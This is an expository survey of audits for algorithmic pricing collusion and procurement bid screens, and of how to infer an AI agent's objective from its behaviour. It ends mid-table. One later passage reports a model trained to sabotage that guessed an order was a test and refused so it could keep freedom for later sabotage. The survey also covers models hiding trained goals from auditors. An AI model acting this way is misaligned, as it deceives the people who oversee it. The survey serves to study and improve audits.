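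The 2024 version of the audit required a seller to give every price some chance of being charged in every round, so a shop that never charged $3.00 because it preferred $2.99 couldn't take part. In the refined version, omitting $3.00 counts very little against the shop. Sales at $3.00 can't exceed sales at $2.99, so the shop could have missed at most one cent per sale. Large gaps above the prices a seller uses still count heavily against the seller. Hartline, Wang and Zhang prove that no audit can be more lenient than this and still reliably fail sellers with high calibrated regret, which means their upper bound is sharp.

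### The pass rule and the data it needs

The regulator chooses a target for learning regret. The auditor calculates pessimistic regret at each possible cost, takes the lowest result and adds a margin for sampling error. The seller passes if the total is at most twice the target.

With enough data, a seller whose pessimistic regret at its true cost is below the target will probably pass. A seller whose pessimistic regret is at least twice the target at every possible cost will probably fail. There is no guarantee either way for sellers in between.

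The audit can require an enormous amount of data. Suppose there are ten prices of up to $1, the target is 5 cents and the regulator wants 95% confidence. The seller posts a random price in 2% of rounds, so each price has a probability of at least 0.2%. This adds at most 2 cents to the seller's learning regret. The formula in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* then requires about 170 billion rounds. If the seller instead chose evenly between only two prices, the audit would require about 6 million rounds, but the auditor would have to assume the worst case for the other eight prices.

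The formula gives a number of rounds that is always enough, and a typical audit might need far fewer. Hartline, Wang and Zhang acknowledge that the required number is large, suggest the audit mainly for online markets with very frequent sales, and leave reducing the number as an open problem.

The audit can also work without recorded probabilities if the algorithm changes its behaviour slowly, because the auditor can then estimate the probabilities from how often each price appeared recently. But there is no test yet for whether an algorithm changes slowly enough.

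### What a pass or a failure means

The result applies to one run of the algorithm. Suppose a seller secretly flips a coin to choose between a collusive program and a competitive one, and gets the competitive one. The seller passes the audit, and Hartline, Wang and Zhang would pass the seller even if the auditor had evidence of the coin flip, because the seller's conduct was competitive.

They argue that an audit based on market data has no alternative. The transcript after the coin flip is identical to that of a seller that always runs the competitive program. Even if the algorithm posted every price and the auditor had unlimited rounds, the transcript wouldn't show what the other program would have done. A pass therefore doesn't certify the software for another market, or even for the following month.

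Failing the audit shows that a seller's prices didn't come close to maximising its own profit, round by round, at any cost the regulator considers possible. It doesn't show what the seller was maximising instead, or what anyone intended. An algorithm can fail even if its developer told it only to maximise its own profit. A seller can also fail simply because its software is bad at setting prices. Hartline, Wang and Zhang don't think this is a serious objection, because companies use pricing software to increase profit and many good algorithms are available. That may justify requiring sellers to pass, but a failure still doesn't prove collusion.

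### High prices that look like high costs

Hartline, Wang and Zhang simulated two competing sellers to test how much it matters that the regulator doesn't know a seller's cost. The sellers had costs of 0.1 and 0.2 and chose among 19 prices from 0.05 to 0.95. Both used Q-learning, a common algorithm that keeps a running estimate of how much each price will earn. They posted the price with the highest estimate, except when exploring at random 1% of the time. The researchers ran 100 simulations of a million rounds each.

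In most runs, the sellers ended up charging 0.60 and 0.65, above the 0.50 and 0.55 they would have charged in the most profitable equilibrium. This version of Q-learning doesn't remember the rival's prices, so neither seller could have been punishing the other for price cuts. Hartline, Wang and Zhang attribute the high prices to statistical mistakes that the algorithm makes by treating the market as stable while the rival is also changing its prices.

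At seller 1's true cost of 0.1, the estimated learning regret was about 0.012, so the seller would fail the audit with a threshold of 0.006. At an assumed cost of 0.3, the estimate was about 0.003, so seller 1 passes if the regulator considers that cost possible.

More data wouldn't solve this problem. If the rival charges 0.65, then 0.60 is the best of the 19 prices for any seller whose cost is between about 0.21 and 0.31. Seller 1 behaves exactly as an honest seller with a cost in that range would. Learning regret at a cost of 0.25 was still low when the researchers calculated it from the true demand instead of estimating it.

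The two estimates also show how much the regulator would need to know about seller 1's cost. Estimated learning regret is a convex function of the assumed cost, so between any two costs it can't rise above the straight line joining its values at those costs. It must therefore have fallen to 0.006 by a cost of about 0.23. To catch seller 1, whose true cost is 0.1, the regulator would have to rule out costs of 0.23 and above.

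The simulation left out the pass rule's margin for sampling error. If the algorithm explores all 19 prices equally often, that margin is about 150 after a million rounds at 95% confidence. Since no price exceeds 0.95, including the margin would make every seller fail, even a perfectly competitive one. The simulation is good evidence that unknown costs can hide high prices, but it doesn't show that the audit would work in practice if the costs were known.

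Seller 1 gave its algorithm the correct cost, but a seller could deliberately enter a false one, and the transcript might look the same. Hartline and colleagues accept both gaps because regulators of human sellers have always had to deal with firms that act as if their costs were higher than they are.

### A fixed rule and an inquiry into costs

Hartline, Wang and Zhang propose handling unknown costs by combining two approaches from US antitrust law. Under a per se rule, a practice such as price fixing is illegal whatever its effects in the particular case. Under the rule of reason, a court examines a practice's purpose, its effects and the market where it took place.

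The audit would be a per se rule. Any seller that uses a pricing algorithm would have to pass, and failing would be a violation even without proof of an agreement. They consider this fair because any seller can pass using existing algorithms, whatever its rivals do. They contrast the audit with San Francisco's 2024 ban on automated rent-setting, which is also a per se rule but, in their view, excludes algorithms that would have made the market more competitive.

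The regulator would then apply the rule of reason to the range of costs. If a seller passes only at a surprisingly high cost, the regulator investigates what costs are reasonable in that market and repeats the calculation with a narrower range. In the simulation, an inquiry that put seller 1's cost at no more than 0.15 could have changed the result from a pass to a failure.

This is a sensible division of labour, but it means that the most difficult question, what the seller's costs are, must be answered from outside the data. A regulator can look up the wholesale price of petrol. It would find it much harder to establish what one more hotel night or software subscription costs the seller, who has an incentive to argue for a high figure. Requiring software to log the cost it was given would help when an honest seller uses a bad algorithm, but not when a seller enters a false cost.

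In his 2026 review, Hartline still recommends low calibrated regret as the legal definition of competitive behaviour, with unknown costs as a caveat. A seller that deliberately commits to a high price so that others will follow can look the same as one that does not know what price to charge. Neither is competitive by his definition, and a regulator can establish that a seller is not competitive without deciding whether it colluded.

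Investigating the seller's costs doesn't help if the cost changes during the audit, because the method assumes one cost throughout. An honest petrol station could set the right price for each day's wholesale cost and still fail, because at any single cost it would appear to charge too much on some days and too little on others. Sylvain Chassang and colleagues developed tests for procurement auctions that allow costs to differ from round to round, but those tests use the bids of every participant.

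## Screening for collusion without accusing honest bidders

In a sealed-bid auction for government construction work, the lowest bidder usually wins the contract at the price it bid. In Japan the bids then become public, so an auditor can work out whether a firm would have won with a bid it never made, assuming its rivals' bids stayed the same. By contrast, the auditor of a pricing algorithm knows little about sales at prices the seller didn't charge.

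Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2021) used bidding records to put an upper limit on the share of bids that competition could explain. Their study, *Robust Screens for Non-Competitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions*, published in *Econometrica* in 2022, is the most developed case of a bound made for enforcement. The bidders were firms run by people, and none of the data come from AI systems.

A firm is competitive in their sense if its bid maximises its expected profit from that auction, given what it knows and how its rivals bid. Its costs can change from one auction to the next, and firms can have any amount of information about one another's costs, including none.

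### Too few close losers

Chassang and colleagues studied 7,111 auctions held by Japanese cities between 2004 and 2018, and 78,272 held by a national ministry between 2001 and 2006. They measured the gap between each bid and the best rival bid. Very few gaps were close to zero, so firms rarely lost by a small margin. When the researchers removed the winning bids and compared the losers with one another, they found no such shortage of small gaps, which rules out rounding of bids as the cause.

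A competitive firm would take advantage of that empty space. Suppose a firm bids ¥100 million in each of 100 auctions and wins 20 of them. If no rival ever bids between ¥100 million and ¥101 million, the firm could have bid ¥101 million every time, won the same contracts and earned ¥20 million more. Let D(ρ) be the share of auctions a firm would win if it raised every bid by a fraction ρ. Competition then requires

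(1 + ρ) × D(ρ) ≤ D(0).

In the example, D(0) is 20%, so a 1% higher bid should reduce the firm's share of wins to 19.8% or less. Economists call this a test of elasticity. The firm passes if a 1% higher bid would reduce its chance of winning by about 1% or more. The auditor doesn't need to know the firm's costs, because a firm that wins fewer contracts after raising its bid also avoids the cost of doing that work. Any positive cost therefore makes raising the bid more attractive.

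The inequality is about what firms expected, but the auditor sees only what happened. Chassang and colleagues connect the two by assuming that firms have correct beliefs on average and learn the results of past auctions. Over many auctions, the average chance of winning that firms expected then approaches the share of auctions they won. This holds only if the auditor selects auctions using information the firm had when it bid. For example, the auditor can select all bids above a certain amount, but not just the auctions a firm won, because the firm's share of wins among those is 100% and it must usually have expected a lower chance of winning.

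### The largest share that competition can explain

A simple pass or fail would hide how widespread the problem is, so Chassang and colleagues turn the test into an optimisation. For each bid, they look for a cost and a set of beliefs that would make the bid a good choice. Write c for the cost as a fraction of the bid, and d(ρ) for the firm's believed chance of winning after changing its bid by a fraction ρ, which can be negative. The bid is competitive if, for every change the auditor considers,

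(1 + ρ − c) × d(ρ) ≤ (1 − c) × d(0).

The auditor may also limit the markup, the percentage by which the bid exceeds the cost. The optimisation then finds the largest share of bids that could satisfy these conditions. The average beliefs across all bids must still match the observed chances of winning, allowing for sampling error. A computer can solve this by trying many possible beliefs and choosing how many bids to assign to each.

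Bids from Tsuchiura, a city north-east of Tokyo, illustrate how the limits arise. Bidders there would have lost almost no contracts by raising every bid by 0.08%. If they would have lost none, any competitive firm with a chance of winning would have raised its bid, so only bids with no chance of winning could be competitive. Firms won with 22.6% of their bids. The optimisation minimises the number of non-competitive bids by treating 22.6% of bids as certain to win and the rest as having no chance, so at most 77.4% could be competitive. The published limit is 87% because it allows for sampling error.

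A 2% price cut would have raised the chance of winning from 22.6% to 66.2%, but whether it would have raised expected profit depends on the markup. With a markup of 2.5%, a firm that wins earns about 2.44% of its original bid without the cut and only 0.44% with it. Its expected profit would fall from 0.55% to 0.29% of that bid. The unused price cut alone would therefore rule out competitive bidding only if markups were above about 3.1%.

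The two changes together rule out much more. After the increase, only bids with no chance of winning could still be competitive. If a 2% cut would have given such a bid a chance, a competitive firm would have made the cut, because it could have expected a profit of 0.44% of its bid whenever it won, instead of nothing. So a competitive bid must have had no chance even after the cut. Since 66.2% of bids would have won after the cut, at most 33.8% can be competitive.

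| Changes to the bid | Limit without sampling error (approximate) | Published 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Raise it by 0.08% | 77% | 87% |
| The same, or reduce it just enough to break a tie | – | 86% |
| The same, or cut it by 2%, with markups of at least 2.5% | 34% | 40% |

The 87% figure requires no minimum markup, but the 40% figure depends heavily on one. If markups could be below about 2%, a 2% cut could mean working at a loss, and adding that cut to the analysis would rule out little more. Earlier studies of American highway contracts estimated markups of 0.1% to 24% in Michigan and 2.9% to 26.1% in California, so a minimum of 2.5% is not obviously safe. Chassang and colleagues defend a minimum by arguing that a firm would bid only if it expected to recover the cost of preparing the bid. Some of that earlier research estimated this cost at 2.2% to 3.9% of a project's estimated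 cost.

Tsuchiura is also a favourable example, because two of the researchers had already found evidence of collusion there and the team chose the changes so that they would give clear results.

The bounds aren't sharp, because Chassang and colleagues don't require beliefs to match the data separately for every combination of bidder, bid and cost. They left this requirement out because it would take more data and demand more sophistication from the bidders. The true limit on the competitive share may therefore be lower than the one they report.

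### Results for firms and known cartels

For the rest of the analysis, Chassang and colleagues fixed the changes at a 2% cut, a tie-breaking cut and a 0.1% increase. They capped markups at 50%. The national auctions let firms bid again if every first bid was above a secret limit, so for those auctions they also had to assume how much a lower first bid could damage a firm's prospects in later rounds.

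Across all the auctions, price increases alone revealed very few non-competitive bids, probably because honest and collusive auctions were mixed together and close losers from the honest ones partly filled the gap. Results for individual firms were more informative. With a minimum markup of 2.5%, the upper bound on the share of competitive bids was below 100% for 18 of the 30 most active firms in the city auctions and 24 of the 30 in the national ones. At a 5% error rate, only one or two firms in each group would be expected to fall below 100% by chance. The lowest bound for any firm was 86% in the city auctions and 71% in the national ones, so at least 29% of the bids from the firm with the 71% bound were non-competitive if the assumptions hold.

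Japan's Fair Trade Commission investigated four groups of firms that bid in the national auctions: makers of electric traffic signs, bridge structures, floodgates and pre-stressed concrete. After the investigations began, the shortage of close losers disappeared in every group except concrete. The concrete firms initially denied the charges and seem to have continued colluding for some time.

The upper bound on competitive bids also rose after the investigation in the three groups with enough data. This is the best evidence that the screen detects collusion, but the later samples were small. When Chassang and colleagues reduced the confidence level from 95% to 90%, the floodgate firms also appeared to have continued colluding. That result disappeared when they considered a bid increase of 0.2% instead of 0.1%. They suspected that the smaller increase had lost the firms no contracts only because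 there were so few bids.

In the city's auctions, bids of at least 90% of the reserve price, the most the city would pay, also looked less competitive than lower bids. That fits collusion, since cartels aim to raise prices.

A comparison with a Swiss screen is less reassuring. That screen flags auctions where the gap between the two lowest bids is large relative to the spread of the losing bids, and it helped lead to sanctions against eight firms. Among the most active Japanese firms, its results were almost uncorrelated with the bounds. Chassang and colleagues suggest this is because the Swiss screen uses no information about price cuts. Even so, a regulator shouldn't treat the size of a firm's bound as a measure of how much it colluded.

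### How a screen can help a cartel

Once firms know how a regulator looks for collusion, they can change their behaviour, and they might even use the screen to enforce a cartel. *Screening Adaptive Cartels* (Ortner, Chassang and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a theoretical example. Suppose two firms with no costs compete for a contract in every period, and the government will pay up to $1. If both bid $1, each wins half the time and earns $0.50 per period on average. Each firm values a dollar in the next period at only 40 cents today. Colluding forever is then worth about $0.83 to each firm, while undercutting the other once is worth almost $1, so the cartel can't last.

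Now suppose the regulator checks the record for sudden jumps in the winning bid, which can mean that a cartel has formed or collapsed, and penalises both firms if it finds one. A firm that undercuts its partner starts a price war, which triggers the investigation. If the penalty is large enough, neither firm will undercut the other, so the screen keeps the cartel together.

Ortner and colleagues propose that regulators use safe tests, which a competitive firm passes with probability approaching one as the data grow, whatever its costs and information, and even if its rivals are colluding. A cartel then can't keep its members in line with the threat of an investigation, because a member that leaves and bids competitively can expect to pass. Each firm needs its own test, since a member could still fear an investigation if one firm's failure counted against everyone.

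The same property protects competitive industries. Their expected loss from screening is at most the penalty multiplied by the chance of a false alarm, which shrinks towards zero. Ortner and colleagues prove that, as the monitored period grows, any equilibrium with a safe test comes close to one that was already possible without a regulator, so screening gives cartels no new way to collude.

A test for too many near-ties shows how safety works in practice. Suppose preparing a bid costs at least 2.5% of the reserve price, so no competitive firm would bid with a smaller profit margin. If such a firm often lost by less than 0.5%, it could earn more by bidding slightly lower. The proof shows these narrow losses can happen in at most 0.5/2.5, or 20%, of auctions on average. If the regulator fails firms only when the share exceeds 30%, a competitive firm's chance of failing after 1,000 auctions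 is below 0.7%.

This test can also break up a cartel. In the simplest version of the model, two equally efficient firms profit most from colluding when both bid the reserve price, so they always tie and fail the test. To pass, they must sometimes accept a lower price. If they are only just patient enough to collude, the lost profit makes undercutting worthwhile and the cartel collapses. The example assumes that the government cancels any auction with only one bidder, which stops the firms from taking turns to bid.

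Cartels that survive will adapt to the test. Ortner and colleagues prove that, in equilibrium, firms almost always pass a safe test, so a regulator that announced one and saw few failures couldn't conclude that there were few cartels. The test's benefit would come from what cartels had to give up to pass it.

Close losing bids may be missing because competition authorities often look for bids that are suspiciously close together, and a cartel could avoid attention by keeping its losing bids well above the winner's. In Tsuchiura, winning bids were also rarely close to the reserve price, as one would expect from a cartel avoiding near-ties. This evidence is only suggestive, because a cartel with a mediator coordinating its bids could produce a similar pattern. If cartels responded to the new screen by filling the gap, more of their losing bids would be just above the winner's. A small price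 cut would then look more profitable to the losers, and the firms might fail the screen for that reason instead.

A regulator can also combine a safe test with any other screen. The combination is still safe if the regulator investigates only firms that fail both. For example, it could use a cheap but unreliable screen to choose which firms to examine, then apply the safe test to those firms.

These results depend on the model of the market. The regulator must include the firms' true circumstances among those it considers possible. For example, a screen that assumes markups of at least 2.5% may fail honest firms with thinner margins. The results also require enough auctions and a chance of false alarm that shrinks fast enough to offset any increase in penalties. They assume that winning a contract doesn't change a firm's later costs.

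### Errors, future costs and weak tests

As with the pricing audit, a firm can fail these tests without colluding, for instance by misjudging how its rivals bid. Chassang and colleagues reply that the gains from a price cut were large and the firms had many chances to learn. They also point out that random mistakes would blur the gap around the winning bid instead of creating it. These are good reasons to doubt that error explains the whole pattern, but they don't rule out that explanation for a particular firm. The tests also can't distinguish an explicit agreement from tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high without an agreement.

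Future costs are a harder problem. A construction firm with a lot of work may not want another contract because it would make later projects more expensive. This acts like an extra cost today, which could explain why the firm doesn't cut its bid. But it would also give the firm more reason to raise its bid, so it can't explain why close losing bids are missing. A firm that gains experience from each contract has the opposite incentives, which could explain why it doesn't raise its bid but not why it passes up a profitable cut. Chassang and colleagues therefore consider future costs an unlikely explanation for their data. Their argument is strongest where the same firm neither cuts nor raises its bid, because each explanation accounts for only one of these choices.

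*Collusion in Public Procurement* (Chassang and Kawai, 2025) describes a related test that compares firms that barely won with firms that barely lost. Even if past contracts affect firms' future costs, chance should decide very close competitive auctions, so the narrow winners and losers should be alike. In the 1980s, dairies around Cincinnati agreed that whichever firm already supplied milk to a school district should keep the contract. Existing suppliers there made up about three-quarters or more of the narrow winners but only about a fifth of the narrow losers. Outside Cincinnati, there was no significant difference. This test needs a reasonable number of close auctions, whereas the missing-bids test works best when there are very few.

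By design, safe tests also miss a lot of collusion, because a firm passes if any permitted combination of costs and beliefs could explain its bids. Mixing competitive and collusive auctions weakens the tests further. Chassang and colleagues accept this because investigating an innocent firm is disruptive and expensive, and they note that the tests still flagged firms in industries the authorities had investigated.

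### A wrapper for pricing algorithms

The procurement tests look for missed profits after the fact. For AI pricing systems, Chassang and Ortner (2022), in *Regulating Collusion*, propose preventing them as they arise. A seller could use any pricing AI, but the AI would only recommend a price. A second program, which they call a pricing wrapper, would set the actual price and record the seller's costs, profits and prices, along with the AI's recommendations.

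Like calibrated regret, the wrapper tracks how much more the seller would have earned by replacing one price with another every time it used the first, but it does so separately for each level of cost. It also tracks how much more the seller would have earned by switching to the AI's recommended prices. Suppose the wrapper charges $200 for a hotel room whenever the cost is $50. If occasional experiments suggest that $180 would earn more, it shifts towards $180. If the AI's recommendations do better than any fixed price for each level of cost, the wrapper follows them most of the time.

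With a known learning algorithm, the wrapper can push these missed gains towards zero, and so build in the low learning regret that *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* proposes checking in an audit. Because it keeps separate accounts, it could handle a petrol station whose wholesale price changes daily. Regulators wouldn't have to understand or approve the AI inside, but they would have to check the seller's costs, as in the audit.

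Chassang and Ortner argue that wrapped algorithms couldn't collude by rewarding high prices and punishing price cuts. Their argument requires every seller to use a wrapper. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that a seller that optimises against a single algorithm with low learning regret can still keep prices high. Even if every seller used a wrapper, prices wouldn't always be low. If customers find it hard to compare shops, sellers may all charge the monopoly price because each is maximising its immediate profit.

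Chassang and Ortner do not test the wrapper in a simulated or real market. Their guarantees apply in the long run and do not establish how long the wrapper would take to work or which markets it would suit. The wrapper also considers only immediate profit. A new company might reasonably charge less than the price that maximizes immediate profit to gain experience or build market share, and the wrapper would push its price up.

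Allowing the wrapper to take future profits into account would help such a company, but it could also make collusion possible again. Chassang and Ortner give the example of a firm that promises to keep prices high as long as its market share doesn't fall. The firm may have a genuine reason to protect its share, because large-scale production can reduce costs, but its competitors could also understand the promise as a threat to start a price war if they take its customers.

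## What makes the range narrower

An auditor can narrow a range by assuming more or by learning more, but not every new fact helps. Each end of the range corresponds to a situation that fits everything the auditor knows, and a new fact moves that end only if it rules out that situation.

The auditor had to allow for learning regret of up to $0.40 at $6 for the seller who never charged $7, whatever the seller's cost. A short trial at $7 could lower that figure, but seeing the seller's accounts or a million more sales at $5 and $6 wouldn't.

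### Watching the same agent in a second environment

Records from one environment don't show whether an agent values an action for itself or for what it leads to. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that a second environment can settle the matter for a softmax agent with known precision β. In one environment, the auditor can assign any value v(s) to being in each state s, and exactly one reward function will then fit the behaviour:

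r(s, a) = (1/β) × log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v of the next state).

If the same rewards apply in a second environment, where actions have different effects or the agent weights the future differently, the formula must give the same r(s, a) in both. This gives one equation for each state and action, with only two unknown values per state. If the environments differ enough, the equations determine the reward function up to a constant added to every reward.

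A small example shows the mechanism. A booking assistant recommends either a cheap hotel or an expensive one, and a cheap recommendation makes the traveller 50 percentage points more likely to return for one last booking. Let d be the extra immediate reward for recommending the cheap hotel and V the present value of a return visit. If β is 1 and the assistant recommends the cheap hotel 73% of the time, then

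d + 0.5V = 1.

An assistant that prefers cheap hotels fits this (d = 1, V = 0), and so does one that would rather sell the expensive hotel but values repeat business (d = −1, V = 4). If travellers became less loyal, so that a cheap recommendation raised the chance of a return by only 20 points, the first assistant would still recommend cheap hotels 73% of the time, but the second would do so only 45% of the time. If the auditor observes 45%, then d + 0.2V = −0.2, and the two equations give V = 4 and d = −1.

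The estimate of V is much more sensitive to error when the change is small. If the effect on return visits had fallen only from 50 points to 49, the two assistants would have recommended the cheap hotel 73% and 72% of the time. A one-point error in the second frequency would then change the estimate of V by about 5, compared with about 0.13 after the larger change. Cao and colleagues point out that real data always contain such errors, so in practice the equations must also be stable.

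### Watching an agent with different rivals

Rivals create a further ambiguity. Suppose a pricing agent gains 2 from entering a market when its rival charges full price and nothing when the rival discounts. If the rival discounts half the time, the agent gains 1 on average, the same as an agent that gains 1 whatever the rival does. The two would behave differently if the rival discounted 80% of the time, because the first would gain 0.4 on average and the second would still gain 1.

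Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, prove that changes in rivals' behaviour and changes in how actions affect the future can't replace each other. If payoffs can depend on the situation and the rivals' actions in any way, the analyst needs at least two versions of how actions affect the future. With M states and B possible combinations of rivals' actions, the analyst also needs

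(MB − 1)/(M − 1)

different patterns of rival behaviour, rounded up. With ten states and three rivals that each enter or stay out, that means nine patterns. If the analyst assumes that the rivals' effects simply add up, five are enough.

These counts show when a unique answer exists, but not how well it can be measured. A rival that entered 50.0%, 50.1% and 50.2% of the time would provide three patterns but almost no information. Liu and Lin show that a tenth of the variation requires about a hundred times as much data, or about ten thousand times as much if the payoff depends on two rivals jointly.

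Data on American and Southwest, two airlines run by people, illustrate the problem. Southwest was active in 95.4% of the 2,204 observations, so the data contain little evidence of how American behaves without it. Even the best-measured effect of Southwest on American's payoffs had an interval 52.7 units wide on the log-odds scale, while American's observed behaviour spanned 8.9 units. Shrinking the interval to 8.9 units would take about 35 times as much information.

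### When the objective changes as well

Both results assume that the agent's rewards stay the same from one environment to the next. Liu and Lin write that without this assumption "each measurement would be a separate game". An operator might well retrain its assistant when travellers become less loyal, or put more weight on commission when a rival cuts prices. The frequencies of 73% and 45% could then come from two different objectives.

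A rival's reaction is less of a problem if the auditor records it, because the rival's new behaviour is part of the new environment. The reaction is a bigger problem when the operator responds by changing the system's objective, or when the system is still adjusting and its choices don't yet reflect any objective well.

The auditor can allow for a limited shift in d instead of assuming there was none. If d may have moved by up to 0.3 between the two observations, V lies between 3 and 5, and the original d lies between −1.5 and −0.5. The conclusion that the assistant earned more from the expensive hotel would fail only if d had moved by 0.6 or more. After the change from 50 points to 49, the same allowance of 0.3 would leave V anywhere from −26 to 34. The auditor therefore wants a large change in the environment, but that also gives the operator more reason to retrain.

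### Experiments and systems that recognise them

An auditor who runs an experiment can create two environments, test the same version of the system in both on the same day, and choose the comparisons that reveal most. The recommender's weight on user benefit, w, lay between 0.2 and 0.5. The auditor could offer the recommender two items, one with 1.4 more revenue and the other with 4 more user benefit. The recommender will pick the first if w is below 0.35 and the second if w is above it, so either choice halves the range. Five such tests, each halving the remaining range, would reduce its width from 0.3 to less than 0.01. If the revenue gap were 3.2, the test would be useless, because the recommender would make the same choice for every w in the range.

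This assumes that the recommender makes no errors. If it makes errors, the auditor has to repeat each test many times. Randomly assigning the pairs to accounts makes hidden influences, such as a sponsor's payments, unrelated to the test, but the payments still affect the choices.

Some experiments reveal less than they appear to. An auditor might pay a rival to change its prices and watch how the pricing agent responds. This shows how the agent's payoff depends on the rival, but it doesn't provide the second version that Liu and Lin's theorem requires unless the payment also changes how the agent's actions affect the future.

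A system may also recognise the experiment, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, warns that a model may then behave differently. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) describe a model they had trained to sabotage Anthropic. A fictional employee ordered the model to release another AI system without permission. In its written reasoning, the model considered that the order might be a test, and that refusing might earn it more freedom for sabotage later. It looked up the employee's authorisation code, found that it didn't exist, and refused, which an auditor who saw only the refusal would have recorded as good behaviour.

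If recognising a test can only make a system behave better, the test still gives a valid lower limit on how often the system misbehaves. Suppose the booking assistant steers users to a costlier option in 10% of test sessions. If it recognised up to half of the sessions as tests and never steered users in those, its rate in the others was between 10% and 20%. If it might have recognised every session, even a test with no steering would put no upper limit on how often it steers real users.

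### What the operator's logs add

Different logs narrow different bounds. In the simulation of two pricing algorithms, a reliable cost record would have shown that the seller whose high prices suggested high costs did not have them. A record of settings that revealed β would reduce the hotel assistant's range of possible weights on commission to a single value. A list of the items a recommender considered would show which alternatives it actually rejected, and a version history would show whether two observations came from the same model.

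The operator writes these logs, so the auditor needs to know which ones can be checked against outside evidence. If a certain price is logged as having a 10% chance in each of 10,000 rounds, it should appear about 1,000 times, and fewer than 900 appearances would be strong evidence that the log is false. To detect a false cost entry, the auditor would need invoices or a supplier's records, because cost entries can't be checked against prices in the same way.

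An operator could also give the auditor false answers. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated developers who answered a query with the model's response to a different input, and tested detection on 1,500 small classifiers. Access to the model's internal calculations was decisive for detection, and the early layers helped most.

### Looking for a hidden goal inside the model

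Internal access matters less for some other questions. When Goyal and colleagues estimated how differently a classifier treated two groups, more queries and a larger analysis program helped more than internal access did. When they tried to detect lies by language models, they got most of the benefit from the first internal layer they opened. Further layers didn't always help with kinds of lies the detector had not seen in training.

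Several exercises have tested whether auditors can discover an objective. Researchers train a goal or habit into a language model, usually train the model to conceal it, and ask auditors who don't know the answer to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such an exercise with four human teams in 2025. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) gave an AI agent the same task. For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours among them, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests. Treutlein and colleagues used two harmless models and three saboteurs, which they didn't train to hide.

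| Exercise | Auditor and access | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Human teams, one limited to querying the model | Three of four teams; the query-only team failed |
| Anthropic | AI agent with chat, training-data search and internal tools | 13% of single runs; 42% with many runs combined |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | AI agent with chat only | 35.5% of runs |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | The same, plus the most effective prompting tool | 58.0% of runs |
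| Treutlein and colleagues | AI agent alone | One of three saboteurs |
| Treutlein and colleagues | Human reviewing the agent's transcripts | All five models classified correctly |

Internal tools and training-data search were key to Anthropic's result, although the researchers tested their agent on the exercise they had used to develop it. Results were less favourable in the larger set of models, where the most helpful tools used a second AI model to write many varied prompts. Internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost 4 points on the models with the strongest training against confessing. For the hardest group, the average across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

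The trouble was partly that agents used the evidence poorly. One internal tool pointed to competitive programming problems, directly relevant to a model that cheated on coding tests, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles. In the sabotage exercise, the AI agent usually flagged individual transcripts correctly but lost the evidence when it averaged over thousands of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside (2026)*, a review of research on models' internals, also reports that current tools, such as activation oracles, which describe a model's internal state in words, have not clearly helped auditing agents.

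In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) examined when internal evidence adds anything to a model's answers. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules, for example about which car to buy. Some models explained their rule truthfully, some gave no explanation and some described a false rule. An AI auditor saw ten decisions and had to predict others. When the models didn't explain themselves, the auditor was right 75.0% of the time without internal evidence and 79.7% of the time with the best internal tool, which estimates how much each input affects the decision. With truthful models, asking for the explanation worked better than any internal tool.

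Zhong and colleagues also prove that the internal reading can't raise the best achievable accuracy if it contains no information about the model's next decision beyond what the queries and explanations already provide. Most of the tools they tested came close to this case. They mainly detected which inputs were present, not which ones determined the decision.

These exercises measure how often a search finds a goal, which is different from bounding an objective. Sheshadri and colleagues let their agent make ten guesses and counted a run as successful if any guess was right, but in a real audit there is no known answer to check the guesses against. If the auditor confirms a guess by experiment, the result can exclude every objective that would not produce that behaviour. A search that finds nothing makes a hidden goal less likely but excludes no objective. Suppose an auditor initially thinks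 there is a 10% chance of a hidden goal and could recognise a correct guess. A failed search lowers that chance to about 4.5% if such searches find 58% of hidden goals, but only to about 8% if they find 22%. These figures hold only if real hidden goals are as easy to find as planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planted ones may be easier, because narrow training changes a small and readable part of the model.

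### Precise predictions from a loosely bounded objective

A regulator may care less about the objective than about what a new rule would do. Kline and Tamer (2024), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games*, show how to predict this when the data are consistent with many objectives. For every value in the identified set, they compute all the equilibria possible under the new rule and collect the resulting predictions, and they prove that this collection is sharp. Their application to airline entry took less than an hour on an ordinary computer. For a single agent making a series of decisions, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, in *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*, derive sharp bounds on outcomes such as a policy's average effect on welfare.

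The entry game with two AI agents shows how precise such a prediction can be. Agent 1's loss from competition, d₁, could be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.583, and d₂ anywhere from 0.40 to 0.615. Suppose the regulator charges each agent 0.1 to enter a market. If the agents don't randomise, both enter with probability

(0.9 − d₁)(0.9 − d₂).

The data require (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂) to equal 0.25, so a larger d₁ comes with a smaller d₂, and this probability stays between 15.7% and 16.0%. The share of markets that neither agent enters is exactly 1%, whatever the losses are. But agent 1 could be alone in 22% to 64% of markets, because the model still doesn't determine who gets the contested ones. The regulator can therefore predict how much competition the fee would leave, but not which company would gain.

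The narrow predictions depend on how the agents behave after the change. Kline and Tamer argue that an analyst may want to allow randomised choices under a new rule even if there are none in the old data. If the agents might randomise in contested markets, up to 22% of markets could have both agents and up to 7% could have neither. All these figures also assume that the agents' gains are uniformly distributed, as in the original example.

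### Reporting the range in layers

An auditor can show what each assumption contributes by starting with the weakest and adding the others one at a time. For the booking assistant that faced two environments, the regulator might want to know how often it would recommend the cheap hotel to travellers who will never return. With no future business to consider, that depends only on the original d:

| Assumption or fact added | Original d | Cheap hotel recommended |
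|---|---|---|
| Softmax choice with β = 1, one environment | Any value | 0–100% |
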